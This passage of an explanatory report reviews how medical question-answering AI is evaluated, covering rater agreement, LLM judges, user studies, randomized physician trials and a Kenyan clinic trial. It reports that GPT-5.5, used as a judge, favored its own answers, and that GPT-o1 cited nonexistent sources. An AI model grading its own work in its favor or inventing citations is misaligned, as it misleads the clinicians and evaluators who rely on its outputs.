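The NYU raters also agreed little on single answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement. But they ranked the systems alike. Each of them gave about 150 ratings, and averaging that many cancels out most of the random variation.

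Low agreement therefore matters most for small differences and small samples. Random disagreement tends to shrink a real difference, so it can't easily create a lead of 30 points. But Gemini's lead over Claude on accuracy was only 2.1 points, with wins in 28.5% of comparisons and losses in 26.4%. If that difference were real, a study would need nearly 10,000 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Real-POCQi had 1,156, spread over six pairs of systems. Results for a single specialty are even less reliable because each specialty had only about 39 comparisons on average.

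Physicians disagree even when they score answers with a detailed rubric. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers in 78 cases, and their scores differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) looked for the causes of such disagreement but left about 82% of the variation in the physicians' judgments unexplained. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is not known how much of the unexplained part came from stable differences of opinion and how much from fatigue or haste.

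### LLM judges beside specialists

Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same pairs of answers and the same five questions that the specialists had. To measure agreement, they compared each model's ranking of the four systems with the specialists' ranking. Four systems make six pairs of systems per dimension, or 30 over the five dimensions. The table converts the average Kendall correlations into the number of these pairs that each model put in the same order as the specialists, assuming no ties.

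| Judge | Average Kendall correlation | Pairs in the specialists' order (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| All three together | −0.067 | 14 |

Tossing a coin would get 15 right on average. GPT-5.5 did worse than that mainly because it favored its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility, while the specialists ranked them last. Combining the three judges didn't fix this, which casts some doubt on the NYU study's use of an LLM panel for HealthBench. All three models on the NYU panel were also graded in the study, in the same versions.

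Feng and colleagues write that the judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best system. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the combined panel can have done so on every dimension, because a judge that always put OpenEvidence first would have at least 15 pairs right. The judges also reported larger win differences than the specialists did, so a vendor that relies on an LLM judge may overstate its lead.

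Some of the disagreement is less serious than it seems, because the specialists rated Gemini and Claude almost equally on accuracy. The researchers also ran the judges with minimal reasoning and no examples, so a more careful setup might do better.

LLM judges do much better on narrow questions. *MeditronFO* used 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians had judged whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion. One LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, agreed with the physicians slightly better (macro F1 0.698) than they agreed with one another (0.672). Deciding whether an answer mentions kidney function is easier than deciding which of two answers is better for a clinician. A rubric replaces the harder decision with several easier ones, but the quality of the test then depends on the rubric.

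### Blinded and unblinded ratings

Physicians who know they are reading an AI's answer might trust it too much or too little. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, compared blinded and unblinded ratings at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel. Five physicians took part, and all the questions came from their own difficult cases.

In the unblinded stage, each physician put five cases to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, asking up to ten questions per case, and rated the results from 1 to 5. In the blinded stage, each physician submitted five new cases and received four answers to each in a uniform format, three from the same systems and one written by a researcher without AI. The median rating for the LLMs' answers was 4.0 in both stages.

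This is weak evidence that blinding makes no difference. The second stage also used different cases and had somebody else operate the systems. The researchers calculated that their sample could reliably detect only differences of at least about a quarter to half a point. Blinded physicians preferred the human's answers for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall ratings were not significantly different.

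In the study, 65% of GPT-o1's citations were to sources that did not exist, while none of OpenEvidence's were. Yet the physicians were about equally satisfied with both, and their ratings correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality. So ratings of "source quality" deserve caution unless somebody has opened the sources.

Raters in the Real-POCQi study had little opportunity to look anything up. The median comparison took 127 seconds, in which someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about 530 words. That is roughly enough time to read two answers and choose between them.

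### Building a rating test

A hospital that wants to compare two products can run a small version of these studies.

- **Questions:** Collect them from the clinicians who will use the system, whatever tool they use now. Keep the details about the patient, remove only what could identify someone, and don't publish the questions until the test is over.
- **Answers:** Get them from all products in the same week and record the versions. Show them as the product would if the aim is to choose a product, or in a uniform layout if the aim is to compare content. Report refusals separately.
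- **Raters:** Have a specialist judge accuracy and safety, and an ordinary user judge clarity and usefulness. Neither should know which product wrote an answer. Ask them afterwards to guess, because blinding has failed if they are mostly right.
- **Ratings:** Use paired comparisons to find the better product, and add a question on whether each answer would be safe to follow. Fix the dimensions before anyone sees the answers.
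- **Length:** Report the results separately for longer and shorter answers. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes another option, the length-adjusted score in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries.
- **Sources:** Have someone open a sample of the citations instead of asking raters for their impression.
- **Judges:** If an LLM does some of the grading, check it against the hospital's own raters first, and don't let a model grade its own answers.
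- **Independence:** The vendor shouldn't choose the questions, recruit the raters or pay them.

Three raters for each of 100 questions would make 300 comparisons. At 127 seconds each, these would take about 11 hours and cost around $1,600 if the raters were paid $150 an hour. One hundred independent comparisons are enough to measure a win difference of 30 points to within about 14 points. The extra ratings on the same questions show how much the raters agree and narrow this margin somewhat.

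Even a clear win in such a test doesn't show that clinicians would make better decisions with the product. Suppose two answers both recommend nitrofurantoin for three days, but only one usefully explains local resistance. Raters would rightly prefer that one, but the patient would get the same prescription either way.

The raters also judge an answer against the question as typed. If a doctor forgets to mention that the patient's kidneys are failing, an answer recommending nitrofurantoin could get top marks from every specialist even though it is wrong for the patient.

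## Testing people who use the system

A user study can measure things a rating misses, because participants type their own questions and researchers score the participants' decisions. Researchers have run such studies on search engines since the 1990s, partly to find out whether engines with better benchmark scores also give users better results.

### Better search engines, similar results

*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) compared two methods of ranking search results. On 14 old benchmark topics, the newer method had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.39, 81% higher than the older method's 0.21. Twelve librarians and 12 graduate students then used both methods to search an archive of Financial Times articles. They had 20 minutes for each of six topics, one of which was to find as many countries as possible that import Cuban sugar.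 They found 33% of the known items with the older method and 39% with the newer one. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

The newer method's 81% lead shrank to 18% when Hersh and colleagues ran the benchmark on the six topics that people had searched. That was about the same as the users' gain. These topics had about three times as many relevant articles each as the earlier ones, which may have made them easier for the older method. The benchmark and user results therefore agree fairly well on average, but not on individual topics. On declining birth rates, the newer method scored four times as high as the older one on the benchmark, but searchers did no better with it.

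Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, repeated the test with factual questions. As before, 24 people took part and did not answer significantly more questions with the better-scoring system, which had a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.35, against 0.27 for the other.

Turpin and Hersh had two explanations. People try several queries for the same question, which can make up for a weak engine. Or users see the better results but don't get better answers from them. For example, one engine might rank the right table for a child's flucloxacillin dose first, and another might rank it sixth. The second engine would have a much lower score, but a doctor using it would scroll down for a few seconds and prescribe the same dose.

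These experiments were too small to detect anything but a large benefit. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues (2008), in *The Good and the Bad System*, used 56 topics and 56 students. For each topic they chose the best and the worst of three search engines, with an average precision of 0.20 and 0.05 respectively. With the better engine, students saved more relevant documents (3.4 versus 2.2) and needed fewer queries. On the quarter of topics where the engines differed least, the number of relevant documents saved did not differ significantly.

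This shows that very large differences in score matter to users. But the design makes the benchmark look more useful than it is, because the "good" engine was whichever of the three had done best on that topic. A hospital has to choose one system for all questions, and the scores of the leading products are usually much closer together than 0.20 and 0.05.

### Clinicians before and after a search

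Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) tested whether searching helps clinicians reach the right answer. They asked 44 doctors and 31 specialist nurses in Australia to answer questions on eight clinical scenarios, first from their own knowledge and then with an online system that searched six sources. One question, listed in *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design*, was whether current evidence supports inserting ear tubes in a child with normal hearing. (It doesn't.)

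Behind the rise in correct answers from 29% to 50%, answers changed in both directions:

| Before the search | After the search | Share of the 600 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 33% |
| Right | Right | 21% |
| Right | Wrong | 7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40% |

The 7% is a small share of all answers, but it is a quarter of the answers that were right at the start. Someone who looked only at the net gain would miss these errors, and they matter because the clinician would have made the right decision without the system. (The published figures don't quite fit together. The table implies that 54% of answers were right after the search, not 50%.)

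The search helped nurses most. They answered 17% of the questions correctly at the start, compared with 41% for family doctors and 35% for hospital doctors, but afterwards the groups did not differ significantly. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same question twice.

Searching does not always help this much. In *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, 23 physicians used sources of their own choice for 13 minutes per question, and their correct answers rose from 18 to 19 out of 46.

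*Do better search engines really equate to better clinical decisions?* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman, 2020) combined this method with Hersh's comparison of engines. The 109 participants were 16 doctors, eight nurses and 85 final-year medical students. Each answered 16 clinical questions without help and then again with a search engine, and the researchers switched between two engines without telling them.

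| Engine | MAP on the benchmark | Right before searching | Right after searching | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.11 | 35% | 53% | 260 seconds |
| Better-scoring | 0.19 | 33% | 54% | 253 seconds |

A search engine with a 73% higher mean average precision (MAP) than another gave users almost no extra benefit. Part of its advantage disappeared when people typed their own queries. On a related measure of ranking quality, its lead was 46% on the benchmark but 9% in the participants' searches, although the researchers had to judge relevance differently in the two settings.

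Of the 562 answers that were correct before the search, 189 (34%) were wrong after it. Some of the initially correct answers must have been lucky guesses, because most questions offered only four choices ("yes", "no", "conflicting evidence" and "do not know").

Van der Vegt and colleagues conclude that search engines are now good enough for medical searchers, and that the main obstacle is interpreting the documents they find. Their measure of interpretation exaggerates this obstacle. It classes participants as poor interpreters only if they read mostly helpful documents and still answered wrongly, so it was bound to differ between right and wrong answers. More convincing evidence is that in 272 of the 767 wrong answers (35%), the participant had read more helpful documents than misleading ones.

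If reading is the bottleneck, a QA system might help more than a better search engine, because it does the reading.

### The public and three LLMs

The largest test of this idea involved members of the public rather than clinicians. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online panel and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

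Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or gallstones, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses per group.

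They also gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, and had GPT-4o play the part of the patient in 300 more conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o as the patient, with an LLM's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public with an LLM | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Members of the public without one of the three LLMs | About 47% | No significant difference from the LLM groups |

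The 47% for the control group is an estimate. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the share who did divided by the share who didn't) were 1.76 times those of the LLM groups (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the LLM groups' responses named one, about 47% of the control group's did.

People who used an LLM were worse at identifying what might be wrong than people who used a search engine, even though the LLMs alone were nearly always right. The LLM users were no better at deciding where to seek care, and all groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

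#### Did exam scores or simulated users predict this?

Bean and colleagues took 236 medical licensing exam questions on the same conditions from the MedQA dataset. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's exam accuracy with the results of the people who had used it. Exam accuracy was higher than users' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and at choosing the level of care in 26 of 30. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

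The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap between the scores. Some scenarios had few exam questions (only six for tinnitus), so their scores are noisy enough to hide a modest relationship. The comparison also tests whether exam scores predict which medical topics users will handle well. But a buyer wants to know which model will serve users best, and three models are too few to test that.

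Simulated users did better than real ones and were much more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. When simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only two to three points better on average. Simulated and real users' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. GPT-4o, which played the patients, worked from a written text and probably described the symptoms more fully and consistently than people do.

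The models date from 2024, and newer ones would almost certainly do better alone. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether that would help real users or only widen the gap. The participants were laypeople who were given a made-up illness. A doctor knows which symptoms matter, so these results can't be applied directly to a system for clinicians.

### Randomized trials with physicians

In an early trial, published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave physicians either GPT-4 plus conventional resources or conventional resources only, and scored their reasoning on written diagnostic cases. The GPT-4 group scored 2 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). The model alone scored higher than both groups, and 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources only. GPT-4 is now a very old model, but many later trials have also found that physicians using an LLM do worse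 than the LLM alone.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) give this summary of Goh's results in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, which reports their own, more recent trial with GPT-5. The 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, worked through up to ten complex cases and listed up to three diagnoses for each. One group had no help. The other group gave its diagnoses, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had written in advance, and could then revise them.

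The third trial, *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI* (Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues, 2026), compared Arkangel AI with traditional search. Specialists who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers on six criteria of validity. The research team included people from the company that makes Arkangel AI.

| Trial | Model | Tasks | Comparison | Result (95% confidence interval) |
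|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | Written diagnostic cases | Conventional resources | 2 points better (−4 to 8) |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | Up to 10 kidney cases | No resources | 57.5% right against 37.2%; adjusted odds ratio 2.8 (1.5 to 5.2) |
| Castano Villegas and colleagues | Arkangel AI | 4 cases with 4 open questions each | Traditional search | Median validity 2.83 against 2.46, difference 0.38 (0.17 to 0.54); adjusted odds ratio 2.42 (0.82 to 7.16) |

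The nephrology result is the clearest gain, but the comparison was easy to beat because doctors in the control group couldn't look anything up, as nephrologists normally can. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a ready-made suggestion may lead to more careful thought than a live chat.

The two groups may also have differed from the start. Before they saw any suggestion, doctors in the GPT-5 group got 25.4% of their diagnoses right, 12 points below the control group. This may be because they had less experience (a median of 10 years against 15), or because they put in less effort knowing help was coming. If they were weaker, the 20-point gain over the control group understates the benefit. The 32-point gain over their own first answers would overstate it if they had been saving effort.

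The Arkangel AI trial is harder to interpret because 202 physicians started and only 71 finished. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if people who dislike their assigned tool drop out. The unadjusted comparison favored Arkangel AI, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for the physicians' characteristics (P = 0.11). With 71 people, the adjusted estimate is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a very large benefit. Physicians were no faster with Arkangel AI.

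Bentegeac and colleagues also describe two trials with better results. In Everett and colleagues (2026), physicians working with AI scored 85% under one structured approach and 82% under another, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone. Qazi and colleagues (2026) trained physicians in a lower-middle-income country to use AI before testing them. Physicians with an LLM scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those without one. LLMs can therefore help physicians on test cases, but how much they help seems to depend on what the control group has, how the tool fits into the task and whether users have had training.

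#### Two trials of OpenEvidence

There is little randomized data of this kind on OpenEvidence, the product with the most published usage. One registered trial, NCT07037940, compared it with ChatGPT running GPT-4. The trial enrolled 27 internal medicine physicians at hospitals in Boston and the Bronx and finished on December 30, 2025. Six raters who didn't know which group each physician was in were to score the physicians' reasoning. The registry entry, last updated in April 2026, has no results.

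A trial with 27 people in two groups can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.1 standard deviations, though testing each physician on several cases lets it detect somewhat smaller ones. Both groups used AI, so the trial can't show whether either tool is better than ordinary references.

The other study, NCT07199231, follows 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) at Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts as they use OpenEvidence in their ordinary clinical work. A resident writes down a question, asks OpenEvidence, records a conclusion, checks a standard reference such as UpToDate, and records a final conclusion. This will show how often the reference changes a decision. But the residents don't record what they would have done before asking OpenEvidence, so the study can't show whether OpenEvidence improved their decisions. The registry entry gives September 2026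 as the expected completion date and lists no results.

### Where the gain is lost

Bean and colleagues' data show where correct diagnoses were lost between the model and the user. Given the full scenario, the LLMs named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with people, they did so about 69% of the time, and people named one in their final answers about a third of the time. The larger drop was between the conversations and the final answers.

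Performance drops in conversation largely because of what users type. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steer the model toward one explanation. Others described their symptoms well and still got bad advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

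Part of this loss may not be a failure, because someone who only asks whether to go to the hospital may get good advice even if the model doesn't name a condition.

People had trouble picking the right condition from the LLMs' suggestions. The LLMs mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. People listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of those were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than chance. A longer list of possible diagnoses may score higher on a rubric for completeness while making it harder for the user to choose.

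In the nephrology trial, doctors did not have to type prompts, because GPT-5 had the whole case and its suggestion was already written. Their final score was still only 57.5%, well below the 77.1% that GPT-5 scored alone. In 178 responses, the doctor's first diagnoses were wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, but doctors corrected only 85 of these (48%).

Bentegeac and colleagues call this a failure of uptake and cite interviews in which physicians described filtering an AI's answer through their own reasoning. The doctors would have done better on these cases if they had accepted every suggestion. But a doctor looking at one case doesn't know whether it is among the 23% that GPT-5 gets wrong, and it is reasonable to keep a diagnosis when the suggestion includes no convincing reason to change it. A system that points to the decisive laboratory value may therefore be more useful than one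 that is right slightly more often.

Users can also trust a system too much. Two of Bean's participants treated the LLM as a person when explaining their choices, one of them saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Bentegeac and colleagues report that only one of 69 initially right responses became wrong after an incorrect suggestion, and conclude that such errors were rare. Their percentages imply that the GPT-5 group gave 268 responses, of which about 68 were right at the start. The 69 therefore appear to be all the initially right responses, including those where GPT-5 was right too. The number of doctors who had the right answer and then saw a wrong suggestion must be smaller, and could be much smaller, which weakens the evidence that such errors are rare.

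Clinicians probably lose less than the public at each stage, because they know which details to give and can rule out implausible diagnoses. But OpenEvidence's users often ask about fields outside their own, where they may be more like Bean's participants than the nephrologists.

### Designing a user study

Before involving any patients, a hospital can use written cases to find out whether a QA product helps its doctors answer questions like the one about urinary tract infections. This works only if the hospital makes a few design choices well.

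The control group should have whatever resources the hospital's doctors use now, because almost any product looks good against a group with none. In 2026 many doctors already use an AI tool, so the control group may use one too, and the researchers should record which sources each person opened. If half the control group used ChatGPT, finding no difference would mean that the product is about as good as ChatGPT and other current tools, not that AI is useless.

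An even better design has every doctor do half the cases with the product and half without. Each doctor's results with the product are then compared with their own results without it, so a gap like the one between the nephrology groups' first answers can't distort the comparison. No doctor should see the same case twice, and each case should appear equally often with and without the product.

Researchers who test doctors with a question such as "Has tamsulosin been shown to help a 4 mm kidney stone pass?" have already done much of the user's work. They should instead describe a patient, including details that don't matter, as Bean and colleagues did, and let the doctor decide what to ask. For example, they might list an eGFR of 35 among the laboratory results and ask for a prescription, to see whether the doctor gives the system this value. Specialists should agree on the acceptable answers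 before the study starts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which LLMs outperformed people less often as tasks became more realistic and the people more experienced.

Doctors usually spend less than three minutes on a question, while Westbrook's participants had about ten. The effect of a time limit is hard to predict. In van der Vegt and colleagues' study, participants given three, six or nine minutes per question got 53%, 54% and 54% of answers right after searching. But with three minutes, people using the standard engine changed 16% of all answers from right to wrong, compared with 10% for people using the better engine. This was the only significant difference between the engines' results at any time limit, so it may be a fluke.

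A study without a time limit may miss the main benefit of a fast tool. *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* reports no difference between two ways of searching PubMed and suggests that a tighter time limit might have revealed one. A hospital should test its doctors under the time limit they face in practice and record how long they take.

The main outcome should be the doctor's decision, graded by someone who doesn't know which tool the doctor used. Grading should separate harmless errors, such as prescribing a slightly long course, from dangerous ones. Researchers should also ask doctors how confident they are and report this separately for right and wrong answers. In the nephrology trial, median confidence was 7 with GPT-5 and 6 without it, but whether that increase is good or dangerous depends on whether the doctors were more confident in right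 answers or wrong ones.

To see whether the product's confident wrong answers mislead doctors, researchers need to know what the doctors would have answered without it. They can ask doctors to answer at least some of the cases before using the product, as Westbrook did. But doctors who have already committed to an answer may be slower to give it up.

An accurate system makes few errors, so it is hard to measure how those errors affect doctors. If the system is right 95% of the time, about 15 of 300 answers will be wrong. If the doctors already knew the right answer in half of those cases, only about eight cases remain in which a doctor could be misled. Even if no doctor is misled in any of them, the true rate could be as high as 37%, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. The solution is to plant wrong answers with realistic citations in some cases and tell the doctors afterwards.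 With 40 such cases in which the doctor starts with the right answer, and none in which the doctor is misled, the upper limit would fall to about 9%.

**Sample size.** The 350 answers per tool needed to detect a rise from 60% to 70% must be independent, and answers from one doctor are not. If each doctor answers m cases, and the correlation between two answers from the same doctor is r, the number needed with separate groups is

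answers per group = independent answers × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 350 × 1.9 = 665 answers per group, or about 134 doctors in all. If every doctor instead does five cases with the product and five without, doctors serve as their own comparison, so the correlation reduces the number of answers needed to 350 × (1 − 0.1) = 315 per condition, which takes 63 doctors. At five minutes a case and $150 an hour, their time would cost about $8,000.

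More doctors can't make up for too few cases, however. A result from ten kidney cases may not hold for other kidney cases, so it is better to write 40 cases and give each doctor a different ten.

Researchers also have to plan for dropouts. The nephrologists were unpaid and completed fewer than six of the ten cases on average. If only 35% of doctors finished, as in the Arkangel AI trial, the hospital would have to recruit 180 to end up with 63, and could not be sure that those who finished were typical. Paying doctors for their time and keeping the session under an hour would probably cost less than recruiting the extra 117.

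## Testing in patient care

Written cases can't show whether a system improves patient outcomes, so researchers also have to test systems in ordinary practice. The best evidence from such tests so far comes from a network of primary care clinics in Kenya.

### An LLM in 16 Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. The officers type their notes into an electronic record. A tool called AI Consult sends these notes to GPT-4o at each step of the visit and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

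NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

AI Consult resembles a question-answering (QA) system, but its LLM comments on what is already in the record without the officer asking a question. The boy's clinician had no doubts about her diagnosis, so she would probably not have asked a QA system about it. Clinicians who do turn to a QA system want help, however, so they may take its advice more readily. The result for AI Consult may therefore not hold for a QA system, but anyone who tests one in clinics will face the same design problems.

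Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to use the record system with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). This is a cluster-randomized trial, because each officer's patients form a cluster. The researchers randomized officers instead of individual patients because an officer who learned something from the LLM would have used it on the next patient too.

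The study enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians decided which of the reported events counted as treatment failures. Neither the physicians nor the callers knew which group a patient was in.

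Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) instead favored AI Consult, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How the adjusted result can point the other way

The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures are more common at some clinics than at others, this imbalance distorts the raw rates. The table has invented figures for two clinics.

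| | Without the LLM | With the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

In this invented example, the LLM cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the LLM group does worse overall because most of its patients went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. Something similar probably happened in the trial. Agweyu and colleagues' model allows a separate failure rate for each clinic and each clinical officer, which removes most of this distortion.

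The adjusted figure deserves more weight than the raw one, but there were only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinical officer, so the statistical model had little information about each officer. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, with an interval of about 0.81 to 1.43 even before allowing for clustering, so both analyses are compatible with no effect.

Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored AI Consult. This is weaker support than it seems, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

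### What the trial rules out

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The interval makes a halving unlikely. It also makes a large short-term harm unlikely, since in absolute terms it runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The middle estimate, five fewer failures per 1,000 visits, would be a worthwhile benefit, but the trial's results are also consistent with no benefit. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the middle estimate would mean 2,000 fewer failures a year. The LLM cost four cents per patient, which at that rate is $8 for each failure avoided, not counting software and training.

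It is even weaker evidence about rare harms. Seventeen control patients and 14 in the AI Consult group died or went to the hospital. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, but with so few events, a serious problem that affects one patient in several thousand could easily go unnoticed.

### Fewer errors, similar outcomes

Just before the trial, Penda and OpenAI had studied the same tool in 15 clinics, where Penda gave it to half of the clinicians in each. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors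 (7% to 18%).

Patients in the two groups, however, reported similar results. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, but the later trial, led by other researchers, produced the same pattern. That trial's panel reviewed 2,000 notes and more often found an appropriate treatment plan in those written with AI Consult (adjusted odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34).

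The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports a secondary outcome in its headline, and a reader can easily miss that it was secondary.

Most errors that reviewers find in notes do no harm that anyone would notice within two weeks. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that about 57% of the control group's visits contained a treatment error, while only 2% of control patients in the trial had a treatment failure. If every failure resulted from a treatment error and all such errors were equally dangerous, preventing 13% of the errors would cut the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. A trial would need about 45,000 patients per arm to detect this difference reliably. The reduction might be larger if AI Consult mainly prevents dangerous errors, which is the purpose of the red alerts, or smaller if many failures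 have other causes.

Good decisions can also look like failures to patients. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who received only appropriate medication sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who received any inappropriate medication. A parent who wanted an antibiotic and didn't get one may well return a week later because the child still has a cough, and the trial could count that visit as a treatment failure.

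Ratings of notes partly measure how well clinicians document visits. By the end of Penda's rollout, the typical note was 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without. Raters who have only the note can't tell whether the clinician failed to ask about a symptom or failed to write down the answer. The raters also agreed only modestly about which visits contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22).

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM feedback on care plans at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw each patient, drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined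 the patients saw little or no improvement.

Clinicians also have to act on the advice. In the Kenyan trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed 20% fully and 57% partly, and the panel thought their responses were justified in only 28% of cases. During most of its own rollout, Penda had coached clinicians and shown them how often they left red alerts unresolved. In the first month, before the coaching began, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which was not statistically significant. The trial added no such measures.

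The control group may also have benefited from the tool. The trial began four days after the 11-week rollout ended, and clinicians in the rollout had learned to avoid some of the mistakes that triggered red alerts. If the researchers assigned everyone to new groups for the trial, about half of the control group had just taken part in the rollout.

### How many patients a trial needs

For an outcome that each patient either has or doesn't have, the number needed is roughly

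patients per arm = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two arms. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005² = about 10,800 patients per arm.

The trial needs more patients than this because patients of the same clinician are not independent. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied their sample size by 1.5 to allow for this clustering, and they expected to lose 10% of patients to follow-up. With the same allowances, the trial would need about 18,000 patients per arm, or 36,000 in total, four times the number they planned for.

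The extra patients can't all come from the same clinicians. A factor of 1.5 with 90 patients per clinician implies a correlation of about 0.0056 between two patients of the same clinician, so even an unlimited number of patients from one clinician provides only as much information as about 180 independent patients. The trial needs 21,600 independent patients, which requires at least about 120 clinicians. At 90 patients each, it requires 400 clinicians, several times Penda's clinical staff.

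A trial of a QA system would probably have to be larger still. If clinicians consult the system for one patient in four and only those patients can benefit, the average benefit is a quarter as large and the trial needs about 16 times as many patients. Researchers could avoid much of this increase by enrolling patients only when the clinician asks a question, and using software to randomly assign either the QA system or the usual search tool.

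The next table applies similar calculations to other outcomes, before any allowance for clustering.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the consultation | 4.4 to 3.1 minutes | 62 |
| Treatment error in the notes | 57% to 50% | 800 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failure | 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 |

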